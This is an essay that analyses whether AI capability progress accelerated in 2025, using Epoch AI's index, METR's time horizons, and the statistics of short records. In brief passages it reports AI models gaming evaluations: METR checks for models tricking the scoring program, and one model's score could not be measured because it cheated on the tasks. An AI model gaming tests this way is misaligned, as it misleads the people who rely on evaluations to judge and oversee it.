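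The formula does not determine the scale's zero point or unit. Adding 50 to every capability and difficulty would leave the expected scores unchanged, as would doubling them all and halving the slopes. Epoch AI fixes both by assigning 130 to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) and 150 to GPT-5 (August 2025). Every other score is relative to those two.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* rates each model with a single number, which is a crude simplification. The paper acknowledges that one number cannot really capture what AI models can do, but uses one to find out whether the simplest version of the method would produce informative results.

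### Calendar years compared

Epoch AI published a table of ECI scores based on data from 1 September 2026. It covers models released from 2023 to mid-August 2026. For an earlier analysis, Epoch AI fitted the index to models going back to December 2021. The two fits differ slightly, but both show the same gain for 2024.

| Year | Best model at the end of the year | Earlier fit | September 2026 fit | Gain during the year |
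|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | GLaM | 109.0 | – | – |
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 118.6 | – | 9.6 |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 125.8 | 126.2 | 7.2 |
| 2024 | o1 | 142.3 | 142.7 | 16.5 |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | – | 155.1 | 12.4 |
| 2026, to mid-August | Claude Fable 5 | – | 162.5 | 7.4 |

On these figures, 2025 brought less progress than 2024 alone, and about half as much as 2023 and 2024 together. Gavin Baker had predicted more progress in each quarter of 2025 than in either 2023 or 2024, but even the largest quarterly gain, 5.1 points in the fourth quarter, was smaller than the gain for 2023. The figures also contradict Jack Clark's milder expectation that progress would speed up in 2025.

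The 90% interval for GPT-4 runs from 120.8 to 130.1. If its true score were at the top of that range, the index would have risen only 12.6 points in 2024, about the same as in 2025, so progress in 2025 may have matched 2024. It is much less plausible that progress in 2025 exceeded 2023 and 2024 combined. Even if GPT-3.5 and GPT-5.2 Pro were both at the top of their intervals, the index would have risen about 15 points in 2025 and about 20 over the two earlier years.

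Only 2024 came close to meeting the claim, with a gain of 16.5 points compared with 16.8 for 2022 and 2023 together. The 0.3-point difference is not meaningful, because few benchmark results exist for the older models, so their scores are uncertain. The interval for GLaM, a Google language model, runs from 89 to 116. Depending on where in that range its score falls, the gain for 2022 and 2023 could be as high as 37 points, more than twice that of 2024, or less than 10. Epoch AI also advises caution with individual scores from before 2023.

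Another difficulty is that Google never released GLaM. The first released model in the earlier fit is OpenAI's InstructGPT, from January 2022, which scored 104.6. If the best released model scored about this much at the start of 2022, the released frontier gained about 14 points that year instead of 9.6, and the gain in 2024 was clearly smaller than the gain over the two years before it.

The claim could hold on one benchmark and fail on another, even for the same models. ARC-AGI and WeirdML have the same difficulty, 145.4. Putting the table's frontier scores into the formula gives expected gains on ARC-AGI of about 1 percentage point in 2023, 34 in 2024 and 52 in 2025, so the 2025 gain exceeds the previous two years' combined. On WeirdML, the expected gains are about 27 points in 2024 and 24 in 2025, so the claim fails. The results differ because ARC-AGI has a steeper slope, which concentrates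 most of its rise in the short period when the frontier passed its level of difficulty, and that happened in 2025.

### How much depends on the dates

Most of the progress in 2024 came late in the year. The frontier rose by less than 4 points between January and early September, and by almost 13 after OpenAI released its first reasoning models on 12 September. The last 6 of those points came from the full o1 model, which Epoch AI dates to 17 December.

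If OpenAI had released o1 about two weeks later, the best model at the end of 2024 would have been o1-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at 136.6. The index would have gained 10.5 points in 2024 and 18.4 in 2025, slightly more than the roughly 18 points for 2023 and 2024 together. With a required margin of 1.25, like the one in the sample claim about 2027, the result would have been undecided instead of a clear failure.

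Counting models from their announcement would have had the opposite effect. OpenAI's o3 scored 147.1 when it was released in April 2025. If the version announced in December 2024 was equally good, the index rose about 21 points in 2024 and only 8 in 2025.

The result changes again when years run from July to June. Between the end of June 2024 and the end of June 2025, the frontier rose 17.5 points, from 130.0 to 147.5. It had risen only about 11.4 points over the previous two years. That single year therefore brought about 1.5 times as much progress as the previous two combined, assuming the uncertain score for GPT-3.5 is accurate. The next twelve months brought 15 points, less than the 21 gained in the two years before them.

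The July-to-June comparison gives this result partly because the reference period includes a long pause. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. No later model has led for much longer than three months. The July-to-June result does not make Baker's prediction correct, because he was predicting progress in the calendar year 2025. But progress did rise sharply, and comparing calendar years splits the rise between 2024 and 2025.

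### The newer scores

By early December 2026, Epoch AI had updated the index, with o1 at 141 and the best model at 173. Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6* lists an OpenAI model released on 11 December 2025 at 157. This must be GPT-5.2 Pro, because Epoch AI's *GPT-5.2* gives 155 for the standard version released the same day. The top score therefore rose by about 16 points in 2025 and by another 16 in the first eleven months of 2026. In November, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *AI #195* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on the index, so the two companies are probably tied for the top score.

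The estimated gain for 2025 thus rose from 12.4 points to about 16, though the models hadn't changed. Shifts of a few points are normal. GPT-5.5 Pro, for example, scored 159.4 in Epoch AI's May 2026 table and 161.7 in September. The fitting method also seems to have changed in the autumn. In September, Epoch AI calculated its intervals by refitting the index to 500 resampled versions of the data, whereas its current method is Bayesian and directly produces a range of plausible values for each score.

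Such shifts have a large effect on comparisons between neighbouring years. Because o1 marks both the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, lowering its score by 1.7 points takes 1.7 points from 2024's gain and adds them to 2025's, changing the gap between the two years by 3.4 points. GPT-5.2 Pro's score also rose by about 2 points, and together these changes are enough to cancel the lead 2024 had in September.

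It is therefore unclear whether the gain in 2025 was larger than in 2024. If GPT-4 still scores about 126, the 2024 gain was about 15 points, slightly less than in 2025. But the score for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet has fallen from 134.3 to 133, and GPT-4's may have fallen too, which would make the 2024 gain larger. The conclusion that 2025 gained less than 2023 and 2024 combined looks much more secure. It would be wrong only if GPT-3.5 now scored above 125, which is more than 6 points higher than its score in the earlier fit and above the top of its interval in that fit.

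The year 2026 will almost certainly fail the same test, since it would need a gain of about 30 points to beat 2024 and 2025 together. The sample claim about 2027 is also demanding. The frontier has gained about 32 points since the end of 2024. If it stays at 173 through December, it will have to reach about 205 in 2027 to match that gain, and about 213 for the claim to succeed by the required margin.

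### What the index leaves out

Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated. Each must produce a score between 0 and 1, which excludes Elo ratings based on people's comparisons of two models' answers. A model built for one purpose can get a low score even if it is excellent at that purpose.

The choice of benchmarks can also affect how large a year's gain appears. On MATH Level 5, a set of difficult competition problems, o1 scored 95% and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 57%. On SimpleBench, which Epoch AI classes as a test of conceptual reasoning, o1 scored 40% and Claude 41%. An index of benchmarks like MATH would put o1 far ahead, while an index of benchmarks like SimpleBench would put the two about level. Giving mathematics more weight in the ECI would therefore tend to raise o1's score and increase the gain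 for 2024.

In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* acknowledged that its evidence for faster progress came mainly from mathematics and programming, because few benchmarks in other fields cover enough generations of models. Progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

Some of the scores come from developers, who can choose which results to publish. Epoch AI tries to offset this by running its own tests and using independent leaderboards, which also report unfavorable results. Developers can also tune a model to do well on particular benchmarks, and there is some evidence that those who publish their models' weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, do this more aggressively. If such tuning became more common over time, the index overstates recent gains, and 2025 fell even further short of the claim than the index shows.

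Epoch AI also publishes separate indexes for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model with a mathematics score of 160 and a general score of 155 is better at mathematics than expected from its general score. But Epoch AI scales the separate indexes to the same level as the general one, so they cannot show whether AI models as a group are better at mathematics than at programming.

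## Testing the claim with the length of tasks AI can complete

A point on the ECI doesn't correspond to anything outside the index, whereas METR's time horizon uses a familiar unit, the time a task takes a skilled person. On this measure, a claim like Gavin Baker's about 2025 is easily true if progress is counted in minutes but clearly false if it is counted in doublings.

### How METR measures a time horizon

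METR needed tasks easy enough for GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, and hard enough for the models of 2025. No single benchmark covered that range, so METR combined three, as Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains. The first contains 66 small steps from a programmer's work that each take a person 1 to 30 seconds. The second, HCAST, contains longer tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The third, RE-Bench, contains research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

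METR then times people on the tasks. It hires professionals with about five years of experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to work as fast as they can. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times, which a single slow worker affects less than the ordinary average. If one person takes one hour and another takes four, the geometric mean is two hours and the ordinary average is two and a half. According to Nguyen and Fithian, people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, so it used an expert's figure instead.

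Next, the AI model attempts the same tasks using a scaffold, which is software that lets it run commands and see the results. The model now makes six attempts at each task. In the original version it made about eight, according to *METR Time Horizons*. A program scores each attempt as a success or a failure, and METR's staff review suspicious successes in case the model tricked the scoring program instead of doing the work.

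Finally, METR fits a curve to the results. If p is the model's chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, the curve is

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β × log₂(t)

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A stronger model has a higher α, and β is how much the left side falls each time the task length doubles. At the 50% horizon the odds are even, so the left side is zero and t = 2^(α/β). At the 80% horizon the odds are 4 to 1, which requires a shorter task.

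GPT-5, for example, has a 50% horizon of 214 minutes and an 80% horizon of 32 minutes in METR's current table. These two points imply a β of about 0.51, so GPT-5's odds of success fall by about 40% with each doubling of task length. Its predicted chance of success is 62% on a 107-minute task and 38% on a 428-minute task.

The time horizon measures the length of tasks by how long they take people, not how long they take the model. METR says AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model's chance of success can vary widely between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

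### From seven months to less than four

Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure in METR's original paper in March 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the best models at the time, had a 50% horizon of just under an hour. The horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) added that the doubling time might have shortened to four months in 2024.

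METR does not use release dates to estimate the horizons, so the method does not build exponential growth into the results. METR found that an exponential fit the data much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date.

In January 2026 METR published Time Horizon 1.1, the version with the larger task set. It retested 14 of its 33 models. The doubling times depend on the version and on which models the fit includes:

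| Models in the fit | Original version | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The figure for the whole period did not change, partly because METR kept the original estimates for models from before 2023. The recent trend became steeper because the estimates fell for the older models it includes and rose for the newer ones. The estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while GPT-5's rose by 55% and Claude Opus 4.5's by 11%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, so the old and new sets of tasks measure slightly different things.

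The change in doubling time makes a large difference to estimated yearly growth. A doubling time of 109 days means horizons grow about tenfold a year, and one of 89 days means about seventeenfold, although no model became more capable between the two estimates. The 95% intervals for the trend since 2023 overlap, at 129 to 211 days in the original version and 107 to 161 in the new one. METR gave no interval for the trend since 2024, which rests on fewer models.

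In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimated a doubling time of about 3.6 months (about 110 days), or tenfold growth a year. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The doubling time is longer than January's 89 days, but the tasks changed, so the difference cannot be read as a slowdown. *METR time horizons now 10x year* had predicted that growth would return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of companies' computing budgets. METR's November figure showed no such return.

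### The calendar-year test

With doubling times this short, each year adds more minutes than all earlier years together, as the growth thresholds imply. The table shows how much more, using the best released model that METR had measured by the end of each year. METR did not retest GPT-3.5, so both versions start from its original estimate of 36 seconds.

| Year | Original version | Gain | Time Horizon 1.1 | Gain |
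|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5: 0.6 minutes | – | GPT-3.5: 0.6 minutes | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4: 8.5 minutes | 8 minutes, 3.8 doublings | GPT-4: 3.6 minutes | 3 minutes, 2.6 doublings |
| 2024 | o1: 39 minutes | 31 minutes, 2.2 doublings | o1: 38 minutes | 34 minutes, 3.4 doublings |
| 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5: 289 minutes | 250 minutes, 2.9 doublings | GPT-5.2: 394 minutes | 356 minutes, 3.4 doublings |

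In the original version, the horizon rose by 250 minutes in 2025 and by about 38 minutes over 2023 and 2024 combined. In Time Horizon 1.1, it rose by 356 minutes in 2025 and by 37 minutes over the two earlier years. The increase in minutes in 2025 was therefore between six and ten times the combined increase in 2023 and 2024.

In the original version, the length of tasks AI can complete doubled 2.9 times in 2025, compared with 6.0 times in the two earlier years combined. In the new version, the figures are 3.4 and 6.0. Progress in 2025 was thus about half that of the two earlier years combined. Epoch AI's September 2026 edition of the ECI gave almost the same proportion.

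Baker's prediction compared quarters of 2025 with the whole of 2024. In Time Horizon 1.1, the frontier rose by 22 minutes in the first quarter of 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and then by 61, 93 and 180 minutes. The average quarter gained 89 minutes, far more than the 34 gained in all of 2024, but the first quarter gained less than 34. Measured in minutes, the prediction therefore holds only if it refers to the average quarter. Measured in doublings, it fails even for the best quarter of 2025, which brought about 1.0, compared with 3.4 in the whole of 2024.

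Whether the data support Jack Clark's milder claim, that progress would speed up relative to 2024, depends on which version of the time-horizon estimates is used. In the original version, the frontier doubled 2.9 times in 2025 and 2.2 times in 2024, so the pace rose by about a third. In Time Horizon 1.1, the pace was level across the two years. The difference comes mostly from the newer version's lower estimate for GPT-4, which moves part of the gain from 2023 to 2024.

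Some of the current figures are also slightly out of date. In March 2026, after publishing the estimate for GPT-5.2, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting, and its figure for Claude Opus 4.5 fell from 320 minutes to 293. A similar reduction would put GPT-5.2 at about 360 minutes and lower the gain for 2025 to 3.2 doublings.

A correction of that size is too small to make the claim true. For 2025 to have had more doublings than 2023 and 2024 combined, the longest time horizon of any model would have had to pass 40 hours by the end of the year, six times METR's estimate for GPT-5.2. The 95% interval that METR gave for Claude Opus 4.5 in January 2026 ended at about 12 hours. An error in o1's horizon would matter more, since it would change the number of doublings in both periods. But for the claim to hold, o1's true horizon would have to be below about 15 minutes instead of 38, and METR's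 estimate for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which came out two months before o1, is 20 minutes.

Moving the dates makes less difference here than it did with the ECI. If OpenAI had released o1 in January 2025, the gain would have been 4.3 doublings for 2025 and 5.1 for the two earlier years, so the claim would still have failed. With years that run from July to June, for which the claim held on the ECI, the gain is 3.5 doublings for the year to June 2025 and 4.2 for the two years before it. If o3 is counted from its announcement in December 2024, the claim fails by much more, because the gain is then about 5 doublings for 2024 alone and only 1.7 for 2025.

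### Tidier tasks than real work

Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's results have almost no bearing on whether AI will replace knowledge workers. One of his objections is that the tasks are unrealistic, and most of his evidence for this comes from METR itself. A computer has to be able to score every task, which limits how open-ended the tasks can be and how much judgement they require. The tasks do not involve working with or competing against other agents. They rarely limit resources, and a single mistake seldom has serious consequences.

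METR accepts these points. In its original paper, models did worse on messier tasks, and METR later found that their performance dropped substantially when it judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score. In March 2026, METR examined AI agents' solutions that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real programming problems. According to METR's *Notes*, the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of them.

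METR therefore advises reading a two-hour task as two hours of work for a new employee or freelancer. Someone who already knows the project could often do it faster. METR also says an eight-hour horizon would not mean AI could automate all jobs, since most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score.

Lower ability on real work does not by itself change the result of the calendar-year test. Suppose a model's horizon on messy work is always a tenth of its horizon on METR's tasks. The frontier would then have risen from 3.8 minutes to 39 in 2025, which is still 3.4 doublings, and the earlier gains in doublings would also be unchanged. In minutes, every gain would be a tenth as large, so the 2025 gain would still exceed the earlier gains by the same proportion.

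The result would change only if the gap between tidy and messy work changed over time. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from task lengths inside OpenAI and Google that the gap is growing. However, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also reports that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours doubled between March and October 2026. If the gap was already growing in 2025, progress on real work that year was slower than METR's figures suggest, and the claim failed by a wider margin.

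Companies may also have trained their models on work that resembles METR's tasks. *How to game the METR plot* points out that only 14 tasks had lengths in the range where the frontier advanced during 2025. Most were cybersecurity puzzles or machine-learning jobs, and OpenAI had said that it was improving its coding models in these areas. With so few tasks, solving one or two more can raise a model's horizon considerably. The post does not accuse companies of trying to influence METR's results, since they have commercial reasons to train these skills. But if such training made the horizon grow faster than general ability, it inflated the gain for 2025. Even the measured gain was too small for the claim to hold when progress is counted in doublings.

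METR also found exponential growth outside its own tasks, in areas such as self-driving and computer use, but the horizons were of very different lengths. It expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable work, so the 394 minutes is not a general measure of how long a job AI could do at the end of 2025.

### Few human testers

Witkin's other main objection is to the people whose times define the scale, whom he calls an "exceedingly small, biased sample" of the METR researchers' peers. METR describes them as skilled professionals, most of whom attended one of the world's top 100 universities. It adds that its task lengths probably overstate how long an expert would need in daily work, because the testers had little background on each task.

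The data are weakest for the longest tasks. Time Horizon 1.1 includes 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, but METR timed people on only five of them and estimated the times for the rest. The time horizons of the most capable models reached this range at the start of 2026, so the newest horizons depend most on these estimates.

In a reanalysis from late November, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much such problems matter. METR treats each task's human time as exactly known. When ErnestScribbler allowed for the small number of attempts, the failed attempts and the estimates that replaced missing times, the confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider. If all the human times were wrong in the same direction, by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3.

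METR also averages only the times from people's successful attempts. People who would have needed much longer may give up, which makes a task look shorter than it is. Accounting for failed attempts raised the models' time horizons by 28% to 47%.

The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the reanalysis. An error that multiplies all horizons by the same number does not change the ratios between them, so counting doublings can be fairly reliable even where the horizons themselves are not. A possible exception is that METR may have given its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. Those tasks would then look too short, the horizons of the newest models would be too low, and AI would have progressed faster in the latest years than METR reported. ErnestScribbler could not check this and has asked METR for the necessary data.

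### Whether human time measures difficulty

In *The latest AI scaling graph*, a critique that grew out of work with Ernest Davis, Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but rejected rating their difficulty by how long they take humans. One task is to write code that matches payments across time zones and currencies and avoids duplicates. Its full specification is 3,000 words long, and METR lists its human time as 23 hours and 37 minutes. Marcus considered it a good problem but thought the number of hours was a poor description of what a model had to be able to do.

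Toby Ord's *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) gives the reason for doubt: some problems in spatial reasoning or everyday physics are quick for people but hard for AI, while some work that would take people an extremely long time is quick for AI. Ord nevertheless thought the clear trend line suggested that METR was measuring something real. The later reanalysis by Nguyen and Fithian supports this for METR's own tasks, where human time predicts difficulty for AI reasonably well overall.

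The exception they found, that longer tasks are hardly more difficult between 2 and 30 minutes, could change the result of the calendar-year test. The frontier crossed almost all of this range in 2024, when it rose from 3.6 minutes to 38. If the range were excluded, 2023 and 2024 together would account for only about 2.1 doublings, compared with 3.4 in 2025, and the claim would succeed.

That discount is probably too heavy. Nguyen and Fithian's direct estimates of ability closely followed METR's plot, so the models of 2024 seem to have improved about as much as the plot shows. Still, this is the strongest reason to doubt the finding that 2025 fell short, because it affects one year far more than the others.

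### Why 50%

In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph, with a horizon of at least 16 hours. The forecaster Peter Wildeford worried that it had "broken" the graph, because METR had too few tasks hard enough for it. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, replied that this was true only at an arbitrary success rate of 50%, and that METR's tasks still left plenty of room for improvement at 80% and even more at 95%. He also argued that unreliability is the main problem with current AI, and that a graph based on only 50% success does not address it.

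METR also publishes 80% horizons, and the one for Mythos Preview was 3 hours and 6 minutes, less than a fifth of its 50% horizon. METR does not publish 99% horizons because it would need many more tasks, including very short ones, for which human times are hard to measure well. Faulty scoring on even a small share of tasks could also make a 99% success rate impossible to reach, because that rate allows only one failure in a hundred attempts.

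For the claim about 2025, it makes no difference whether the horizon is measured at a 50% or 80% success rate. The best 80% horizon was 10 seconds at the end of 2022, 37 seconds at the end of 2023, about 6 minutes at the end of 2024 and 55 minutes at the end of 2025. It grew by 49 minutes in 2025, compared with about 6 minutes in the previous two years combined, but it doubled only 3.2 times, compared with 5.2 times in those two years. This agrees with METR's view that the trends at the two success rates are very similar. Nobody has comparable data for 95% or 99%, and Marcus is right that the trend at those rates could be different.

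### When models outgrow the tasks

The timing of the year also matters because METR could measure the length of tasks AI can complete much better in 2025 than in the months that followed. In *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy Lee (2026) gives an interval of 5 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. David Rein of METR called the measurement "extremely noisy". The top of the interval is 13 times the bottom, or 3.7 doublings, which is more than the gain for 2025.

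The upper end is so high because Opus 4.6 solved most of METR's long tasks. To estimate the length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks on which the model mostly fails. The results therefore showed that Opus 4.6's horizon was at least several hours, but there was little evidence of where its success rate would drop. Beyond that point the fitted curve is an extrapolation, and one or two tasks can shift it a long way.

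The January 2026 update had reduced the uncertainty a little. METR doubled the number of tasks that take eight hours or more, which lowered the upper bound for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times its estimated horizon to 2.3 times. But the interval was wide again for Mythos Preview, running from 8.5 to 55 hours, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, which also reports that only 5 of the 228 tasks took a person 16 hours or longer. In June, METR could not produce a robust figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol because the model cheated on the tasks.

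Longer tasks are expensive to make. *We’re actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that timing two people on each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work. That could easily cost more than a million dollars, not counting the design of the tasks. If models' time horizon doubles every 3.6 months, it would grow from 32 to 64 hours in less time than many such projects take.

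The new tasks in METR's November 2026 report allow longer time horizons to be measured, but they also make it harder to test the claim for 2026. The increase from GPT-5.2's 394 minutes to 27 hours is about two doublings, whereas METR's doubling time of 3.6 months implies more than three a year. The two horizons were measured on different tasks, so the smaller number of doublings may reflect harder tasks rather than slower progress.

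On either number, 2026 has had far fewer doublings than 2024 and 2025 combined. Those two years brought 6.8 doublings in Time Horizon 1.1. To match them, the frontier time horizon would have to reach about 720 hours, or 18 weeks of full-time work, by the end of December. Measured in minutes, the gain in 2026 had already passed that of the two earlier years by November, at more than 1,200 minutes compared with about 390. To get a precise figure for the year, METR would have to test the best models of December 2025 and December 2026 on the same tasks.

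## Telling a change of pace from noise in a short record

In calendar years, the ECI rose about half as much in 2025 as in 2023 and 2024 together. The result changes if the same scores, from Epoch AI's September 2026 table, are grouped into years starting in mid-March. The frontier rose by 0.3 points in the year from 14 March 2023, by 16.2 in the next year and by 15.9 in the year after that, so the third year's rise nearly equalled the 16.5 points of the first two combined.

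The choice of 14 March matters because OpenAI released GPT-4 that day. A reference period that begins on the 14th starts at GPT-4's level and includes the long stretch when hardly any model improved on it. One that begins on the 13th starts from GPT-3.5, which scored 118.6 in Epoch AI's earlier fit. The two reference years then gain about 24 points, and the third year's gain is well below that.

### Sliding the window

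Repeating the test for every possible year avoids arguing over which year is right. The table shows some of the results. The first four rows use the earlier fit's score for GPT-3.5 as their starting level.

| Twelve months ending | Gain in those months | Gain in the two years before |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March 2025 | 18.1 | 7.9 |
| 31 August 2025 | 20.0 | 11.4 |
| 30 September 2025 | 13.4 | 18.0 |
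| 31 December 2025 | 12.4 | 24.1 |
| 14 March 2026 | 15.9 | 16.5 |
| 30 June 2026 | 15.0 | 21.3 |

The year ending at each of the six month-ends from March to August 2025 brought more progress than the previous two years combined, but the year ending at each of the eleven from September 2025 to July 2026 brought less. The result changed between 11 and 12 September 2025 because OpenAI had released its first reasoning models on 12 September 2024, and their gain moved from the most recent year into the two-year reference period. The gain was 20 points in the year ending 11 September, compared with 11.4 in the two years before it, and 13.4 points in the year ending 12 September, compared with 18.

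The pattern of successes and failures is not random. All six successful years include both September 2024, when o1-mini came out, and December 2024, when o1 came out. All eleven failures start after o1-mini's release. However, the successes depend on GPT-3.5's score, which is uncertain. Its interval runs from 104 to 122, and if the true score were about 108, all six successes would become failures.

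The whole series suggests one unusual stretch in late 2024, followed by gains of 12 to 16 points a year. Whether we can tell if that stretch was a lasting change of pace depends partly on how well such a short record can measure pace.

### How precisely one year can measure the pace

Suppose that n models set records over T years, at even intervals. Each scores somewhat above or below the true trend, by a random amount with standard deviation s. The slope of a line fitted to these models is the estimated pace. Its standard error, the typical size of the mistake in that estimate, is s divided by the square root of the summed squared distances between the release dates and their average. For dates spread evenly over T years, the mean squared distance is about T²/12, so the sum is about nT²/12 and

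standard error ≈ s√12 / (T√n)

With a scatter of 1.5 points and seven record-setting models in one year, the standard error of the estimated pace is about 2 points a year. The true pace usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so a measured pace of 14 points a year is compatible with a true pace of about 10 to 18. One year of data is therefore enough to distinguish a pace of 14 from one of 6, but not from one of 18.

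These inputs are illustrative but fairly close to the data. Seven models set records in 2025, and the 13 reasoning models behind Epoch AI's latest trend line scatter around it by about 1.2 points. A line fitted to the seven record-setters rises by 12.4 points a year, with a standard error of about 1.5.

The formula also assumes that the models are independent draws, but record-setting models are not. A model only counts if it beats the previous record, so a lucky score can keep a slightly better later model out of the data. Several record-setters come from the same company and probably share strengths and weaknesses. The record-setters also share benchmarks, so a flaw in one benchmark can shift several scores in the same direction. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the 2 points the formula gives.

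Collecting data over a longer period helps more than anything else. If companies keep setting records at the same rate, doubling the period also doubles the number of models, and the standard error of the estimated pace falls by a factor of 2.8. The standard error is about 0.7 points a year with two years of data and about 5.6 with six months, which is too large to separate a pace of 14 points a year from one of 6 with any confidence.

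Small changes of pace take years to confirm. A 10% speedup, say from 14 points a year to 15.4, would have made Jack Clark's expectation for 2025 correct. Detecting that difference would take about two and a half years of data on each side of the change, and by then the pace might well have changed again.

Large changes in pace show up much sooner. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026), which compares the danger levels that AI companies define, discusses a threshold at which a model makes AI progress at least five times faster than the trend for at least three months. If the trend is 14 ECI points a year, a fivefold pace would raise the ECI by 17.5 points in three months instead of 3.5, a difference that no plausible scatter in the scores could hide. A doubling would add only 3.5 extra points, which could be due to chance because the difference between two scores has a standard error of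 about 2.1 points.

Investors and commentators often have to judge from less than a year of data. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd cautioned that one result on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps by itself, was only a single data point and might have come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company could not sustain.

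A claim that compares total gains, like Gavin Baker's, has its own margin of error. Call the frontier scores at the start of the reference period, the start of the test year and the end of the test year A, B and C. The test year gained C − B and the reference period gained B − A, so the claim succeeds when

C − 2B + A > 0

The middle score counts twice, which is why small revisions to o1's score change the 2025 result so much. If each score has an independent error of 1.5 points, the difference between the two gains has an error of 1.5 × √6, or about 3.7 points. A result is clear only when the gains differ by more than about 7 points. On current scores, the sample claim about 2027 requires a difference of about 8 points, which is just large enough.

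By the same standard, calendar 2025 clearly fell short, by almost 12 points in the September table. The year to mid-March 2026 was a tie. The year to August 2025 came out ahead by 8.6 points, but its starting score, GPT-3.5's, is uncertain by much more than 1.5 points.

### Three tests for a change of pace

Epoch AI has examined the record three times. In the first study, it used ECI scores from December 2021 to December 2025 for 149 models, 17 of which had set a record. It fitted two straight lines that had to meet, tried 5,000 dates for the meeting point and kept the one that gave the smallest squared errors, 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and by 15.5 points a year after it, 1.85 times as fast.

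To check how much this depended on particular models, Epoch AI refitted the lines to resampled data, in which some models appeared more than once and others not at all. The middle 90% of results ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times for the speed-up and from March 2023 to August 2024 for the date of the bend. The data are therefore stronger evidence that progress sped up than that its pace doubled or that the change came in April.

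A bent line has more freedom than a straight one, so it always fits at least as well. Two standard criteria, AIC and BIC, correct for this by penalising each extra parameter. The bent line scored better on both. Its BIC advantage amounts to an evidence ratio of 5.7, which would take someone from even odds to about 85% confidence in the bend. The bent line also scored better on AIC in 90% of the resampled datasets and on BIC in about 80%.

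The estimated date does not fit well with the idea that reasoning models caused the change. April is five months before the first reasoning model came out, and even the late end of the interval is in August. The method may explain the gap. The two lines had to meet, so the fit could not represent a sudden jump, and a jump in September would have moved the start of the steeper line earlier. Epoch AI analysed METR's time horizon in the same way and found that its growth sped up by 40% in October 2024.

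The study compared the bend only with a single straight line. A curve that steepens gradually, without any break, would also fit better than a straight line. The second study, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* (April 2026), addressed this by testing eight shapes: a single line, a bent line, separate lines for reasoning and other models, and five curves, the steepest of which was a hyperbola.

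Epoch AI tried all eight shapes on four measures: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and an index built from WeirdML, the set of unusual machine-learning tasks. It fitted each shape to the early part of the record, measured how well the shape predicted the later scores, then added one more observation and repeated the process. Under this method, called expanding-window validation, a curve scores badly if it follows past data closely but predicts later data poorly. Epoch AI had decided beforehand to give most weight to predictions up to six months ahead.

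Progress had sped up on three of the four measures, and on those three, separate lines for reasoning models and other models gave the best predictions. Reasoning models had a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. But several of the curves predicted almost as well, so Epoch AI could not settle on one growth rate. Nobody could have drawn the two lines in early 2024, because separating the groups requires knowing what happened next.

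WeirdML was the exception, since a single straight line predicted its results best. It gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggested that companies had not trained their reasoning models for such conditions. The record also contained only about a year of results from before reasoning models, too little to detect most changes of pace. WeirdML is therefore weak evidence that the speed-up was limited to certain kinds of task.

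For the third study, Epoch AI updated the two-line fit with data from 1 September 2026. The line through ten non-reasoning record-setters, from GPT-4 to GPT-4.5, rises by 6 points a year, while the line through 13 reasoning models rises by 14. Epoch AI treated every model after February 2025 as a reasoning model, which it described as a simplification. Other things changed in the same months, including how much compute models used while answering, so the split is better evidence of when the pace changed than of why.

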